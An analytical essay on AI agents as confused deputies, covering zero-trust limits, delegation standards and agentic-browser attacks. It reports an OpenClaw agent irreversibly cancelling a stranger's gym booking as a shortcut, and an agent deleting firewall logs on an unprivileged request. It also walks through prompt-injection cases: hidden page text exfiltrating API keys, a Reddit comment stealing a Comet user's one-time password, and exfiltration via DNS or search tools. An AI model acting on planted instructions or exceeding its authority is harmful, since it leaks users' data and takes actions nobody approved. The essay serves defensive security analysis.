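David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it may lead developers to expect the same kind of fix. But code injection explains how an attacker's text gains influence. A developer combines instructions with an outsider's content and then treats the model's response as if the outsider could not have affected it. This explanation also applies to models with almost no authority. David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The candidate has changed the result even if the model has no access to any account.

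The confused deputy explains the extent of the damage better than code injection does. The same hidden sentence can spoil a summary in one system and empty a mailbox in another, because the second system has authority over the mailbox. Developers who think of the attack as code injection will look for ways to clean or block the text. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Developers who think of the model as a deputy will also ask whether it needs access to the mailbox.

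Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, accept the confused deputy comparison but describe the confusion differently. They write that in traditional cases it is unclear which principal (the party on whose behalf a program acts) the deputy serves, whereas with an AI agent it is unclear what the principal intended.

Their experiment asked an agent running a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, to "summarize this page". The software automatically copied the page's title and description into the model's input, although visitors would not normally see the description. An attacker had written the description to look like a system instruction. It told the agent to check its connection by sending a web request that contained the user's API key, a secret code that gives access to an online service. The agent sent private data in most of the 480 runs, and its reply to the user rarely gave any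 sign of this.

The user's intention was clear enough here, since nobody who asks for a summary wants to send a secret key to a stranger. The model failed to distinguish the page's instruction from one given by the user or the developer, so the traditional description suits this experiment better than the new one. Unclear intent better describes Hossen's integration guide, where the user wanted the page's instructions followed but had not said how far.

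Lan and colleagues also compare their attack to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request that the attacker could not send directly. Normally, the attacker has to control parts of the request. With an agent, the attacker can describe the aim in ordinary language, and the model works out the request. Unlike the confused deputy, this comparison explains why an attacker needs so little technical knowledge of the target system.

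### Instagram's support assistant

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that they apparently asked the assistant to change an account's email address, then requested a password reset. They also had to make their location appear to match the account holder's. The attacks began around April 17, according to Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), and Meta discovered the flaw on May 31. Meta reported 20,225 potentially affected people, but SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* says the true number may be smaller because some account holders may have reset their own passwords.

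Meta's recovery system was a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler. It had the authority to reset passwords, and attackers with no right to the accounts told it which account to reset and where to send the link. They needed no hidden text, so neither indirect prompt injection nor code injection describes the attack. The definition by Siu and colleagues does not quite fit either, because it requires a signed-in user, and a recovery tool serves people who cannot sign in.

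The fault may have been outside the AI model. In Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, a company lawyer writes that the support tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug stopped separate code from comparing the email address in the request with the one on the account. If that is correct, an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have been just as dangerous. The takeovers are then good evidence that a system containing an AI model can be a confused deputy, but weak evidence that the model makes the problem impossible to fix. Meta plans to correct the address check before it brings the tool back, which should stop the attack however persuasively someone writes to the assistant.

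### The gym waiting list

An AI agent removed a stranger from an Australian gym's waiting list with no attacker involved. The agent's user, Andrew, had asked OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, to book his classes, and it found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) reports that Andrew, who was fourth on the list for a class, asked if the agent could move him to the top, and that the agent cancelled the first person's place as a test, which moved Andrew to third. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that when Andrew asked the agent to undo this, it replied that it could not add the person back.

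In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber-security agency, published a notice describing the case as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted (ASD, 2026). This description is more accurate than "confused deputy" because the agent chose the target itself. Andrew had not named the person in first position, and no outsider's text had led the agent to that person.

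The confused deputy in the story was the booking system, not the AI agent. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the system had no safeguard to stop one user from cancelling another's reservation. The gym had given the system authority over every booking, and the system used that authority to cancel a reservation at the request of an agent whose customer had no right to cancel it. Checking that each cancellation request came from the person who held the reservation would have prevented this.

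A defence that tracked untrusted text would have had nothing to block, because Andrew's own request started the sequence. The action may also have served his task, since he had asked to move up the list and did move up. ASD recommends that people review and approve an agent's actions, especially when the agent deals with other people or outside services. Here, a reviewer would have needed to see the cancellation before the agent sent it, because the agent could not reverse it.

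### A harmful task from the user

If a user tells an agent to send abusive messages from the user's own account, the agent is not a confused deputy. The user is entitled to use the account, gives the agent authority to use it and chooses the recipient. The agent correctly carries out a harmful instruction. Siu and colleagues classify a request as jailbreaking when the user tries to get around a model's safety training to make it do a task it should refuse for anyone. One of their examples is a researcher who asks how to turn anthrax into a weapon.

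Other harmful requests do make the agent a confused deputy, because the user wants something that belongs to someone else. In another of the framework's examples, a customer tells a company's support agent to ignore its instructions and explain the company's secret pricing method. Siu and colleagues call this direct prompt injection because the request conflicts with the developer's rules. The request also meets their conditions for a confused deputy if the agent can read the method and the customer has no right to it. The same request from one of the company's auditors could be legitimate.

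## What zero-trust security checks and what it leaves unchecked

Many organisations use an approach called zero trust to check requests for access to their systems. When an employee uses a browser agent, the agent's requests go through the same checks as the employee's own. Whether these checks can stop a confused deputy depends on what information they use.

*Zero Trust Architecture*, by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard that defines zero-trust security. Companies traditionally protected their network with a firewall and gave people who had signed in from inside it access to many systems. An attacker who got past the firewall could move from one system to the next. Under zero trust, companies assume that an attacker is already on the network, so a request from head office has to meet the same requirements as one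 from a hotel room. The aim is to make "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions". Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access it needs.

John Kindervag coined the name "zero trust" at the research company Forrester, but the idea is older. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, was already publicising the limits of relying on a single network boundary. Zero trust is a set of principles rather than a product. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide produced with 24 collaborators, describes example systems that organisations can choose to adopt.

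### Tenets, decision points and enforcement points

The 2020 standard lists seven tenets, three of which matter most for agents:

- An organisation grants access to one resource for one session at a time. It evaluates its trust in the requester first and gives only the privileges needed to complete the task.
- A changing policy determines access. It can take account of the user, the application and the state of the device, as well as the time, the location and past behaviour.
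- The organisation authenticates and authorises the requester before allowing access, and keeps re-evaluating its trust afterwards. It may repeat the checks when someone asks for a new resource or changes an existing one.

When someone requests a resource, a policy decision point decides whether to grant access. A policy enforcement point carries out the decision by opening, monitoring or closing the connection. For example, when an employee tries to open the personnel database from a company laptop, software on the laptop forwards the request to the decision point. If the decision point approves the request, a gateway in front of the database accepts the connection.

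The implicit trust zone is the area behind an enforcement point. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed the security checkpoint and can walk around without another check. They want this zone to be as small as possible, with enforcement points close to the resources they protect, because an enforcement point cannot apply "additional policies beyond its location in the flow of traffic".

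This limit applies both before and after the check. An enforcement point that checks only the start of a session does not check what the user clicks later. Enforcement points also have no control over what happens before a request arrives, which is when an AI agent reads a page and decides what to do. Inspecting the request cannot show that instructions on the page prompted the agent to send it.

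### A request to approve an expense claim

Suppose that a company puts an enforcement point directly in front of its expense system and checks every request, not just the sign-in. A manager can approve claims of up to €2,000. A contractor she has never met files claim 318, for €1,900. His account lets him file claims but not approve them. The claim could then receive approval in three ways:

- The manager reads the claim and clicks "Approve".
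- The manager tells her browser agent to approve claim 318, and the agent clicks "Approve".
- The manager asks the agent to summarise the claims waiting for her. In the notes on his claim, the contractor has written that the summary will be incomplete until someone approves claim 318. The agent clicks "Approve" and then writes the summary.

The standard divides the information for an access decision into five groups, which are the first five rows of the table.

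| | Manager clicks | Agent follows the manager | Agent follows the contractor's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Approve claim 318, from an approved browser | Same | Same |
| Subject | Manager's account, with a recent second-factor check | Same | Same |
| Device | Manager's company laptop, fully updated | Same | Same |
| Rules for the resource | Managers can approve claims up to €2,000 | Same | Same |
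| Threat reports | Nothing relevant | Same | Same |
| Decision | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Who chose to approve claim 318 (not an input) | Manager | Manager | Contractor |

The system would refuse if the contractor tried to approve the claim from his own account. Instead, he gets the agent to approve it by writing a sentence in a field he is allowed to fill in. The agent is a confused deputy because it uses the manager's authority on a claim the contractor chose without her permission.

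The contractor's sentence passed through the enforcement point when the agent opened the claim, but the manager was authorized to read that page. She would also have opened it before approving the claim herself, so even the order of the requests can be the same whether she or the agent makes them.

The first five rows match because the agent works in the manager's own browser on her laptop. A remote browser would connect from a data centre, and an agent with its own account would have a different entry under "Subject". The company could tell from either difference that an agent sent the request, but not whether the agent was following the manager's instructions or the contractor's.

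### The argument and its premises

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A zero-trust system decides whether to allow a request by using information about the subject, the device, the resource and the context.
2. An agent that works in a user's session presents the user's account and device, usually in a context that is normal for the user.
3. Someone else may have chosen the object of the agent's request by writing text that the agent read, and the information in the first premise does not record who chose it.
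4. A zero-trust system can therefore allow a valid request that serves an attacker who has no right to make it.

The first premise comes from the standard. Hossen's tests support the claim that someone else can choose the object. The claim that nothing records this choice is true of the standard's five groups of information, although a company could add a sixth that records it. The second premise depends most on how a product works, and it does not hold for Copilot Actions, for example, because that product has its own Windows account.

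Zero trust can fail in this way, but it still restricts what a misled agent can do. The contractor still cannot approve the claim from his own account, and the agent cannot open the payroll system if the manager has no access to it. Rose and colleagues describe a similar limit for stolen credentials and dishonest employees. An attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account can reach, but zero trust should prevent the attacker from moving further.

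The tenets cover work inside an organisation or with its partners, but not anonymous public services or consumer services. A bank can require a customer to use a second factor, but it cannot manage the customer's home laptop the way an employer manages a work computer. Many of the accounts that people let a personal browser agent use are therefore outside the standard.

### Least privilege for each task

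A defender of zero trust can reply that the company in the example broke the standard's tenet on least privilege. The agent needed only to read the claims to summarise them, but it had the manager's whole session, including her right to approve. If the company had given the agent read-only access, the system would have refused the approval even if the agent had followed the contractor's note.

This reply is correct, so the argument counts only against systems that check the user, the device and the context but let an agent do everything the user can. It does not count against zero trust as an ideal, and Rose and colleagues call the tenets an "ideal goal" that an organisation may not fully achieve.

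Least privilege is hard to apply here because the decision point has no information about the task. The standard bases access policies on people's roles and the needs of the organisation. Approving claims is part of the manager's role, so her account has that right all day. When she asks the agent for a summary, the expense system never receives that request.

The agent could send the system a description of the task, but the system would have to trust that description. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, discusses this problem for access rules that depend on facts such as the purpose of a request. If the surrounding software cannot supply those facts reliably, the decision may depend on facts "produced by the very model it governs". A model that has read the contractor's note could describe the task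 as "approve claim 318".

Least privilege does not prevent misuse of a right that the task itself requires. Suppose the manager says, "Approve the claims that comply with our travel policy." The agent needs the right to approve any claim in the queue, and the contractor can use the note to try to persuade it that claim 318 complies. The company could reduce the damage by lowering the agent's limit to €200, but the contractor could still influence which claims under €200 the agent approves.

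### Behavioural signals

Another reply is that an agent behaves differently from a person. The standard distinguishes systems that judge each request alone from contextual systems, which also use the subject's recent history. In one example, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day, and a contextual system sends an alert when the number suddenly passes 100. In another, an accountant who usually works during business hours tries to open the financial system in the middle of the night from an unfamiliar location.

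An agent could stand out in similar ways, for instance by opening forty claims in a minute, which would help a company that bans agents detect one. A company that allows agents needs to distinguish an approval the manager wanted from one the contractor wanted, and speed wouldn't help because the same agent would make both equally fast. If the manager used the agent every day, its speed could also become part of her normal pattern.

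Checking behaviour is more useful when the attack is unusual. A contextual system could flag the manager's account for approving thirty claims in an hour when it normally approves five a week. It would be unlikely to flag one claim for €1,900 if she often approves claims of that size. Rose and colleagues expect contextual systems to help even when an attacker stays close to normal requests, but their examples all involve large departures from normal. They also warn that asking people to sign in again for behaviour that fits their history makes a system hard to use. This limits how sensitive a company can make its system.

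For public websites, the standard suggests watching for a sudden increase in requests from unknown or outdated browsers, which could indicate an automated attack. An agent running in a customer's ordinary copy of Chrome would not trigger that warning.

### What the standard foresaw about software agents

Section 5.7 of the standard briefly covers "non-person entities", such as AI and other software agents. The agents it discusses manage an organisation's security, sometimes in place of a human administrator. They might change access policies or respond to an apparent attack.

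Rose and colleagues warn that an attacker may "induce or coerce" such an agent to do something the attacker has no privilege to do, which is close to a definition of a confused deputy. They add that an attacker who can interact with the agent could theoretically trick it into giving the attacker greater access. Their standard described the basic problem in 2020, before products such as Comet or auto browse existed.

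Rose and colleagues worried that an agent might have a weaker sign-in than a person, such as a single secret key instead of a password and a second factor. They did not foresee that a browser agent would get its authority from a person's session. An agent in the manager's session benefits from the strong sign-in she has already passed. Making her sign-in stronger would not help the expense system detect the contractor's influence.

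The section also assumes that the attacker interacts with the agent directly, and does not discuss an attacker who leaves text for the agent to find. It recommends regularly adjusting security software so that it mistakes fewer harmless actions for attacks and fewer attacks for normal activity. It offers no specific remedy for an agent that someone has induced to misuse its privileges, and it describes agent authentication as an open issue.

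### The joint guidance of May 2026

In May 2026, six government cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on AI agents in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They describe a confused deputy as a high-privilege agent that a low-privilege user manipulates into doing what the user could not do directly.

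In one example, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates the agent's permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises one of the agent's low-risk tools and sends carefully worded requests through it. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The records look legitimate because the agent carried out each action under its own trusted identity.

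Another of their examples fits the definition, although they list it under behaviour risks. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so it can install software updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this no matter who asks.

The contractor's claim does not quite match the agencies' description of a confused deputy, because the manager using the agent has the right to approve claims. The agencies discuss instructions hidden in outside content separately, as prompt injection.

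The agencies recommend aligning controls on agents with zero-trust principles, and name the NIST standard. They also ask for a central policy decision point to verify identity and authorisation for each request, so that an agent cannot rely on an old decision to allow access. In one of their examples, a customer-support agent keeps using stored decisions after an attacker compromises one of its components, and the attacker gains access to account-management functions.

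Checking every request is stricter than the NIST tenet on sessions, under which an organisation may have evaluated a requester only "sometime recently". It would not change the result for claim 318, because the manager has the same right to approve claims at eleven o'clock as when she signed in at nine. The agencies also want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, which would distinguish the agent's requests from the manager's but would not show whose text led the agent to make them.

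Some of their other recommendations would help more. They want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They also recommend recording what information an agent retrieved, so an investigator could later see that the agent had read the contractor's note just before the approval. Their broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed it strictly would probably not let an agent approve expense claims.

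### What identity and delegation systems lack

The weakness in the expense example also appears in the systems organisations use to pass a person's authority to a program. Many of these use OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account at a service without knowing the password. The program receives a token, a piece of data that proves its permissions. The permissions are usually broad categories called scopes. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "email.send", which allows a program to send email but does not specify the recipient, content or task.

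In one example of how zero-trust checks can fail, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the original task was only to read. The second agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts its request. The service can authenticate the second agent but cannot determine that an email prompted the payment.

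Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping one record of who passed authority to whom for each action, and another of where the information behind the action came from. For claim 318, a complete record of authority would lead from the manager to the agent and then to the expense system. The contractor had no authority to pass on, so he would appear only in the record of information. A decision point needs both records to detect that he chose the claim.

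The position of an enforcement point affects which of this information it can use. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions between the model and the service that carries out the action. A check close to the model can use more information about the task, but an agent may be able to reach a tool by a route that avoids the check. A check at the service is much harder to avoid, but often has only the identity attached to the request's credential. Zero trust moves checks closer to the resource, where they usually have the least information about the task. Their review therefore recommends checks at several positions.

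It also proposes seven requirements for authorising agents and compares them with existing methods:

| Requirement | What is still missing |
|---|---|
| Trace each action through a verified chain of people and programs | A way to reconstruct the chain across organisations |
| State explicitly what the user has delegated | A shared vocabulary for describing tasks |
| Never pass on more authority than a program received | A way for the recipient to verify this across different systems |
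| Limit what an agent can learn by combining permitted sources | Any method that sets this limit according to the task |
| End authority when the task ends or changes | A reliable way to withdraw it across organisations |
| Check each action outside the model | A standard that requires the check everywhere |
| Keep records that an attacker cannot easily alter | A way to match records across organisations |

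The requirements for explicit delegation and checks outside the model matter most for the contractor's claim. The fourth requirement is the least developed. An assistant allowed to read a person's calendar, location and email could infer something private that none of them reveals alone, and checking each source separately would not prevent this.

These findings describe the sources in the review, and the reviewers acknowledge that they could have missed unpublished systems already in use. Two of them rated the methods independently and then settled their disagreements. The reviewers also cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. Even with a complete trace, a digital signature can prove that the manager's key authorised the agent,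 but not that she intended it to approve claim 318.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) make the stricter assumption that an attacker controls everything the model produces. They consider a system secure only if the agent still cannot exceed the authority it received, a stolen credential does not work elsewhere, and the records show who delegated the authority. They derive eight requirements, the most important of which is that software outside the model decides whether to allow an action.

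They then examined three frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The three frameworks met none of the eight requirements by default. MCP met some of them at least partly. For example, it uses short-lived tokens and ties each one to a particular server. All four were still vulnerable to confused-deputy attacks in their default configuration.

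Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a script in place of a model, but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification. The frameworks leave authorisation to developers, so the result shows what a developer has to add, not that finished products lack these controls.

Dantuluri and Sundi also compared nine identity and delegation standards with their eight requirements, and no standard met them all. Some standards tie a token to the program that received it, and others let a program pass on a narrower version of its own authority. No standard both combines these protections each time one agent delegates work to another and requires a check outside the model.

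To fill the gap, they built a broker, a program that sits between agents and their tools. It gives each agent a token for its part of the task and checks that token before every action. They simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker had taken over an agent working for another agent. With a single broad credential, the attacker could perform all 8,100 actions. With the broker, the attacker could perform an average of 1.5, only those the agent's task required. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, a tiny fraction of the time a model needs to respond.

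The average of 1.5 depends on how small the simulated tasks were, so it does not predict the result in a real company. The tests also used no live model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The more general result is that an attacker's reach depended on the task, not the size of the system.

Dantuluri and Sundi report that in their tests the broker blocked the confused-deputy attack, which they describe as an agent using its authority in a way nobody intended. The broker can block such a use only when it falls outside the token. If the manager asked for a summary, the token would allow the agent to read claims, and the broker would block it from approving claim 318. If she asked the agent to approve every claim that complied with the travel policy, the token would have to cover claim 318, and the broker would allow the approval even if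 the contractor's note had caused it.

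## How a browser agent carries instructions from one site to another

Zero-trust security checks a request when it reaches a company's systems. Browsers have an older protection, the same-origin policy, which stops one site's page from reading another's. A browser agent can carry a stranger's instructions to the user's mailbox and bring the mail back without breaking this policy.

### What the same-origin policy controls

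To enforce the same-origin policy, the browser labels each page's scripts and data with the page's origin and lets a script read data only if the two labels match exactly (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*).

Users can move data between origins themselves. Wang and colleagues do not count it as a violation when someone copies a booking number from an airline's page and pastes it into a hotel's form, because the user knowingly chose the transfer. The policy is meant to stop transfers that software makes without the user.

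An agent uses the browser much as a person does. When it moves from one site to another, no script on the second site requests data from the first, so the browser's same-origin check isn't triggered. What the agent has read stays in its interaction history, the record of earlier steps that the framework sends to the model, and the model can write any of it into a later page. Instructions carry over in the same way, so a sentence on a public page can determine what the agent does next in the user's bank account.

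*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) concludes that in an agentic browser, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

### A Reddit comment and a one-time password

In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that a comment on Reddit could lead Perplexity's Comet to give away the user's Perplexity account. In the demonstration Chaikin and Sahib describe in *Agentic Browser Security*, the user opened a Reddit post and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. The agent followed those instructions without further input from the user.

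| What the agent did | Authority it used | Who designated the object | Browser protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the Reddit post and its comments | The user's browser, on a public page | The user | Nothing to block, as the user asked for this page |
| Opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address | The user's Perplexity session | The commenter | The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on Reddit, but did not apply to the agent |
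| Asked Perplexity to email a one-time password for signing in | None of the user's, as any visitor can ask for one | The commenter | The browser treated the sign-in page as a separate site, which helped the attacker |
| Opened Gmail and read the password | The user's Google session | The commenter | The same-origin policy did not apply, for the same reason as before |
| Posted the email address and password as a reply on Reddit | The user's Reddit account | The commenter | None applied, because the reply went from Reddit's own page to Reddit |

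The third step required a new sign-in, but the user was already signed in to Perplexity at its ordinary address. The commenter's instructions therefore added a dot to the end of the site's domain name. A browser treats this as a different host and does not carry the existing session over to it. The separation between origins worked as designed, and the attacker got a fresh sign-in form as a result.

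The agent was most clearly a confused deputy when it read the mailbox. The commenter had no right to the user's mail, but the agent could open it through the user's session. Asking for a summary of a Reddit post does not authorize a commenter to choose which mail the agent reads. Perplexity treats anyone who can supply the emailed code as the account holder, so the commenter could take over the account with the code in the published reply.

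Chaikin and Sahib add that cross-origin resource sharing, which lets a site permit chosen other origins to read its data, did not help either. No script from Reddit ever contacted Gmail, so Gmail did not have to permit anything.

They trace the flaw to how Comet built the model's input, which included part of the page without distinguishing it from the user's request. They advise developers to treat the model's output as unsafe once the model has read an untrusted page, however carefully the input separates the two. They also propose asking the user to confirm immediately before an email is sent. Finally, they propose keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, arguing that a browser that only has to summarise a Reddit discussion does not need access to the user's email.

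### Perplexity's response

Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix two days later, but Brave's retest on July 28 found the fix incomplete. A test on August 13 suggested the flaw was gone, and Brave published its account a week later. It then added an update saying further testing had shown that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack. According to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, Perplexity's head of communications said the vulnerability was fixed and that the company had worked directly with Brave to repair it. Both companies could be right if the fix stopped the demonstrated attack but not variations on it.

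Brave was building its own browsing agent, so it had a commercial interest in the finding, but an audit that Perplexity commissioned also supports it. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes tests the security company ran in April 2025, before Comet's launch. The testers wrote several pages that took the user's email from Gmail and sent it to a server they controlled. In each case the user had only asked for a summary of the page.

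One page imitated a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Its instructions told the agent to open a verification page and copy the text there. The verification page redirected the browser to Gmail, so the agent copied the user's mail. Because the instructions did not need to name Gmail, a check on the address they gave could have missed the attack.

Another page contained a false system warning in which the testers had accidentally made three spelling mistakes. The agent obeyed it, but when the testers corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A filter designer would be unlikely to predict this, and it means that one successful defence is weak evidence that the next attack will also fail.

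Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. Three months after the tests, Brave's researchers reached the same mailbox through a comment.

### Tests on other browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in January and February 2026 and found that they differed widely in what they let an agent read. Many web pages contain frames, which display pages from other sites. The agents in Chrome, Comet, Claude in Chrome and Atlas's agent mode all read the contents of frames from other origins. Brave's Leo, Firefox and Copilot in Microsoft's Edge did not. Copilot appeared not to detect frames at all, but it was the only agent that read all the user's open tabs across different origins without asking.

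The two researchers demonstrated a theft on Atlas, a browser OpenAI has since withdrawn. A test page contained a frame from another site and a form that submitted itself. The agent summarised the page, including the framed content, and typed the summary into the form, which sent it to the page's owner. The attack also worked in reverse, with the frame stealing from the page around it. An advertisement in a frame could steal from the site that displays it in this way.

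Old defences still give some protection against the first version. A bank can forbid other sites from framing its pages, and many browsers restrict cookies in frames. These defences do not protect a page that displays a malicious advertisement.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran a simple test in which they asked each agent to follow a page's instructions. Atlas in agent mode complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The results therefore show that four products gave their agents enough access for an attack across sites, but do not measure how often an attacker would succeed.

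Wang and colleagues measured how often planted instructions led an agent to copy private data from one site to another. They built imitations of ten kinds of site that hold private data, such as banks and pharmacies, and five kinds where an attacker could place text, such as Reddit and Google Forms. In each run, the agent first did a task with private data on one site, then did an unrelated task on a second site that contained planted instructions to write the private data into the page. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

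Atlas did this in 99 of 150 runs. Each of the fifty pairs of sites had only three runs, so the figures for single pairs mean little. Wang and colleagues ran BrowserOS, an open-source browser, 100 times per pair. With GPT-5.4 as its model and hand-written attacks, it leaked pharmacy data to Reddit in 5% of runs and to Google Forms in every run. The attacker controlled the whole page in the Google Forms tests but only a post or comment on Reddit, which may explain much of the difference.

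The agents did not leak anything when the planted instructions were removed from the second site. But even with no attacker involved, BrowserOS copied data from another site's frame every time the user asked it to write a summary of the whole page into a text box.

An agent's memory can also mix information from different sites. After several days of tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals a fictional Alice liked, and it listed animals from pages it had read in earlier conversations. They suggest that a fake banking page could leave a false telephone number in an agent's memory without giving the agent any instructions. A user who asked for the bank's number weeks later might then receive the false one.

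### Missing isolation and two older web attacks

In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* reported attacks on several browsers. It does not name them because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure. The browsers did not isolate the agent's tools from the user's own browsing. When an agent fetched a page, the browser sent the user's cookies with the request, so the agent received the signed-in version. Some agents could also change the user's browsing history.

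Trail of Bits sorts the resulting data movements into four classes: untrusted text entering the chat, private data from the user's accounts entering the chat, data in the chat changing something in the user's browser or accounts, and data in the chat leaving in a request to an outside server. Untrusted text alone can make an agent give false answers. If the agent can also read private data and send it to an outside server, an attacker can use the text to steal that data.

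The study compares several of its attacks with decades-old web security flaws. One is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run inside another site's page, usually because the site mixes a visitor's text with its own code. The script is "reflected" if it arrives in a link and the site returns it immediately, and "persistent" if the site stores it and serves it to later visitors.

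| What the testers did | Older attack in the comparison |
|---|---|
| Used a document to make the agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon | Reflected cross-site scripting |
| Sent an Instagram message that made the agent reveal the recipient's contacts or other messages | Persistent cross-site scripting |
| Used an outside document to make the agent fetch a name from a signed-in service and send it away | Cross-site request forgery |

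Prompt injection against a browser agent resembles cross-site scripting because both turn text into instructions. It is more dangerous than cross-site request forgery because the page behind a forged request cannot read the site's reply, but an agent can read it and pass it on.

Blocking requests to unknown sites did not reliably prevent data theft. The testers had an agent look up invented Wikipedia subdomains that contained the stolen data, which anyone watching unencrypted DNS lookups on the network could read. The testers also combined stolen data with rare search terms and read the result in a Google tool that shows site owners which searches lead to their pages.

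As an immediate fix, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies or history. The Reddit comment could still have sent Comet to Gmail, but the agent would have found a sign-in page. However, this also prevents the agent from using any account until the user signs in again for it. Trail of Bits also suggests replacing broad tools with narrower ones for single services and showing users the exact text that goes to the model, though it expects few people to read long documents before accepting them.

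Its main long-term proposal is to extend the same-origin policy to the agent. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content had entered the chat:

- With no origin on the list, the agent could send requests anywhere.
- With one origin, it could send requests only to that origin.
- With several, it could send none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

This rule would have kept Comet from leaving Reddit after reading the post, but it would also keep an agent from comparing prices at two shops and then placing an order. It would not fully stop the Instagram attack, because the message, the contacts and the chat where the agent could leak those contacts all belong to one origin.

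Wang and colleagues built a less restrictive version called SOPGuard. It labels data with its origin, applies the same label to whatever the model writes from that data, and asks the user before the agent writes that data or text to a different origin. In their tests, it eliminated the violations and slowed BrowserOS by about 2% to 6%. The user can still approve a harmful transfer. The check as they describe it concerns data that the agent writes, and a click on a button such as "Delete" may carry no data from the first site.

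### The site's genuine form

Defences against request forgery, such as a secret in the bank's form or a SameSite cookie, are designed for forged requests that start on the attacker's page.

An agent that follows an attacker's instructions can open the bank's page in a tab. The browser sends the session cookie, and the bank returns a form containing an anti-CSRF token. The agent fills in the attacker's account number and submits the form, so the bank receives a request from its own page with the correct token and cookie. Even the strictest SameSite setting makes no difference if the agent opens the page as though the user had typed its address. Rules against framing do not help either, because the page is not in a frame.

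These defences can show where the request started but not who chose the account number. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call the attack cross-origin action forgery. They judge it possible in Atlas, Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet whenever a prompt injection succeeds. They tested the forged action only on Claude in Chrome, and without a working injection.

A bank can ask for an extra code before it moves money, but this protects the user only if the agent cannot read the code. Comet read one in Gmail during Brave's demonstration. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that researchers at the security company Zenity got Claude's extension to wait for emailed codes and sign in to accounts that required a second factor. The agent could not read a code on the user's phone, but a user who expected the agent to make a payment might type it in.

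### Whether a deceived person could do the same harm

People follow harmful instructions too. A convincing email can persuade an employee to pay a false invoice, and the employee's request then passes the same checks as the agent's. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) found that social-engineering pages were also highly effective at extracting sensitive personal data from web agents built on leading models. If agents were vulnerable only to the tricks that already work on their users, they would add less danger than the demonstrations suggest.

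Agents also follow text that people cannot see. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background were almost invisible to a person, yet Comet extracted the words and passed them to the model along with the user's question. A user who never sees the instructions cannot warn the agent about them. Filters that examine only a page's text would also miss them, because the words are part of an image.

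The same research found that another browser, Fellou, sent a page's content to its model as soon as the user asked to visit it, even without a request for a summary. All the agents Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested could read parts of a page the user had not scrolled to, and Atlas and Claude in Chrome also read elements that the page's code had hidden.

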